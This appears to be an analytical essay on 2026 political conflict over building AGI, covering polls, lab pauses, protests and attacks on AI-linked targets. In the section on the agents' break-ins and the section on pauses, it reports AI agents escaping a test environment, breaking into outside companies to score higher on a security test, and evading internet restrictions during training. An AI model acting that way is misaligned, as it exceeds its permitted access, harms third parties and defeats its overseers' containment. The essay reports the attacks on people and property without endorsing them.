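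Amodei therefore wants developers to slow down together and wants the United States to stay ahead. These aims are compatible, because a country with a two-year lead can give up one year of it to caution and still be ahead. His position is hard to place in de Garis's scheme because he argues for some of what each side wants. If the people running the laboratories want restraint, Terrans have less reason to attack them and more reason to lobby with them.

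### The case for continuing

Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. His argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep going if the Americans slowed, that they are close enough to take the lead, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever risks the Americans run by hurrying. The first assumption is the easiest to attack, since an agreement might slow both countries, but such an agreement would depend on each side's ability to check on the other.

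The third assumption depends on which danger one fears. Who builds powerful AI first matters a great deal if the danger is that a hostile government will use it against its rivals. It matters much less if nobody can control the AI, since an American system could then kill as many people as a Chinese one. People who disagree about which danger to fear can agree on every fact about the race and still want opposite policies.

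Politicians in both parties argue for competing. *AI's economic reckoning* contrasts the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, who wants to freeze data-centre construction, with Josh Gottheimer, a moderate who thinks the country has to "keep building the infrastructure that allows us to lead". It adds that many senior Democrats privately preferred to wait until the next Congress to propose a law on the most advanced models, because they expected to control the House then, as they now will.

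Many voters accept part of the argument too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 American adults, most of whom thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. Most also expected AI to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Very few wanted to stop it completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down. It is hard to slow down and still develop AI faster than China unless China slows down as well.

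Support for racing is weaker when pollsters offer caution as the alternative. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten chose careful development over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The two polls are compatible if people want to beat China but would give up some of the lead for safety.

The medical argument against delay is that people would die whom advanced AI could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths, which is just under 0.4% of the world's roughly eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

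The figure of one half is a generous guess, but the calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and thinks a year of safety work would cut it to 9%, should want the delay. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If he is right, or if the danger is real but a year of research does nothing to reduce it, the delay saves nobody and the 30 million deaths are a pure loss.

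Trump did not refuse every demand. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump publicly said the companies had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

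The accord resembles the first of Amodei's three steps, since both bring in outsiders to check the companies' work, but it doesn't include the other two. It gives the campaigners something on safety but doesn't limit how fast a company can build superintelligence. In the same week, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

### How the agents' break-ins changed the debate

On 21 July 2026, a week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment. Axios reports that the agents had broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a security test. People who warned about losing control of AI had previously relied mainly on theory and laboratory experiments, but could now cite an event with victims.

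The security breach clearly affected the people running the laboratories. Altman, previously a leading advocate of fast progress, said it was the first he had felt "viscerally". He later said that the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to protect itself. The July letter may owe some of its support to the break-ins, but its organisers had probably started earlier, since a week is not long to organise more than a thousand employees of rival companies.

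The effect of the break-ins on public opinion is less clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Seven months before the break-ins, Fox News had already found that most voters favoured caution, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to show whether caution had increased.

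### Who decided to pause

The break-ins also led to the first significant pauses in training. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, announced in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

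OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses came mainly from the companies' own tests, and no law or campaign had forced them. A company stopped when something went wrong in a test or training run, and planned to resume once it thought its safeguards were good enough. Campaigners had no say in when it resumed. One bad test led to a pause within weeks, although the 2023 letter's call for a pause of at least six months had produced none.

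Outsiders played a part. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was one of the victims, disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Without that disclosure, OpenAI might have taken longer to stop. Fear of politics may also have mattered. A company that hopes to sell shares to the public and avoid strict laws has good reasons to look careful, and some of the September incidents involved agents probing American government websites. But OpenAI would have had a strong reason to pause even without any campaigning, because it could not trust its models to stay contained.

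The pauses were too short to give political conflict much more time to develop before AGI. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped for two weeks, that would delay AGI by at most two weeks, unless the company also lost momentum. By 19 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A long pause prompted by tests could change whether political conflict or AGI comes first, because it would delay AGI while the public kept organising. It could also reduce the conflict, if people decided that the companies were dealing with the danger themselves.

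### Protests and lawsuits

Street protests against building AGI have been small. In September 2025 a few campaigners went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London, as The Verge reported. One of those in London asked DeepMind's chief executive to promise to stop releasing more advanced models if the other major companies did the same. That condition addresses a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that stopped alone could fall behind its competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* expresses hope that a government will make this kind of promise possible.

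Disputes over data centres draw many more people, and the meetings are more heated. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. The Soufan Center, a security research group, collected online posts for *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) and found that opponents of data centres write mostly about electricity, water and the economy, and that explicit and credible threats are only a fraction of their posts.

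The most prominent lawsuit between AI companies is about competition to sell AI, not whether to build AGI. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that a judge has set a trial for March 2027 in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of monopolising chatbots. Apple, which they accused of helping, left the case in September after a secret settlement. Musk signed the 2023 letter, but his companies' complaint does not depend on any objection to AGI.

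### Attacks

Police and prosecutors have described four attacks in the United States in 2026 on people or property connected with AI.

| Date | Target | What happened, according to the authorities | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor | Someone fired 13 shots while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep | A note reading "No Data Centers" |
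| 10 April | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters, San Francisco | A man threw a petrol bomb that set a gate alight, then threatened to burn down the office | Fear that AI will cause human extinction |
| 12 April | Altman's home | A passenger in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at it | Not given |
| 21 June | Electricity substation serving data centres in Mesa, Arizona | A man set off an explosive device, burned himself and called for help | Not given |

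None of these attacks killed anyone. The second is the closest to de Garis's prediction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, travelled from Texas to kill Altman. He was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and asked others to join his movement. One section discussed "our impending extinction", according to Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity, charged*. He has pleaded not guilty. His defense may involve his mental health, which came up at a hearing that ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) covered in July.

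The other three are weaker evidence of conflict over building AGI. Five days before the Indianapolis shooting, a city commission approved a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Gibson supported the project, but many residents opposed it because of water, power and pollution. Police had arrested nobody for the shooting by late October. Police booked two people over the shot outside Altman's home, but only for negligent discharge of a gun. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges after police say he tried to* (2026) reports $150,000 in damage to the substation and gives no motive. The man's trial is due to begin in March 2027.

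*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examined violence against AI. According to a Brazilian report on the study, Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), the Indianapolis shooting and the petrol bomb both meet the study's definition of terrorism, which covers attempts to kill in order to intimidate a wider public for a political purpose. The study found no link between the attackers, no organisation behind them and no coordinated campaign.

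This is not yet violent conflict by the standard used here, which requires a group or organised support. The organisations that warn about extinction have refused to support it. Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt to more powerful models, said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had posted about 34 messages in its online forum over roughly two years. None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as ambiguous.

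Europe has had organised attacks, but most of the attackers' case against technology doesn't depend on AI. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, describes a widespread series of sabotage and terrorist attacks in Europe and North America by people hostile to modern technology, including an anarchist cell's arson attack on a construction site in November 2025. *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, suggests that the American attacks may come from a different kind of grievance that doesn't fit the familiar ideologies or terrorist organisations.

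De Garis expected people to assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn their factories once political parties had formed around artilects and alarm had turned to panic. In April, one man allegedly tried to do both in a single morning, in an attack that burned Altman's gate, although no such party had formed and the public had not panicked. Since then, most Americans who worry about AI have expressed that worry mainly in polls. De Garis also thought the public would tolerate early sabotage and assassinations without turning against the machines. The reaction in April was similar, in that the attack won few visible recruits to either side.

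### Whether the same people object

In the October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. If both figures are 80%, at least 60% of adults hold both views (80 + 80 − 100). Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back to kill everybody.

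Most people who are worried about control are also worried about jobs. CBS News likewise found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. Democrats and Republicans divide over the pace of AI much as they do over data centres. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said in the October poll that AI was developing too fast, and almost exactly the same shares opposed a local data centre in the Massachusetts researchers' August survey.

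But the question about human control doesn't identify Terrans, because hardly anyone wants AI to escape control. The executives building it would answer the same way as the people who want to stop them. The share who fear extinction is a better measure of de Garis's conflict. In the poll that The Pulse of NH reports, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI, about half the 65% who saw a high risk of many job losses. That third would still be a very large group if it ever organised.

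The question of whether to build general AI has not divided the country as de Garis expected. His audiences split roughly evenly when he asked them whether to build artilects, but he gave them only two choices. Most Americans, when also offered the option of building AI more slowly, prefer it. De Garis was wrong about what voters want, though he may turn out to be right that no such compromise is technically possible.

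The three disputes draw on the same public but have different organisers. Neighbours run the campaigns against data centres, unions run those over jobs, and researchers and laboratory employees write the letters about superintelligence. The groups' demands can also conflict, since the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* need data centres for their work.

A freeze on new data centres, such as the one Sanders proposed, would offer each group something by protecting households from higher bills, slowing the replacement of workers and leaving less computing power for building AGI. It is the most likely basis for an alliance between them. The letter's signatories would then have to decide whether they want a slowdown or only the ability to bring one about.
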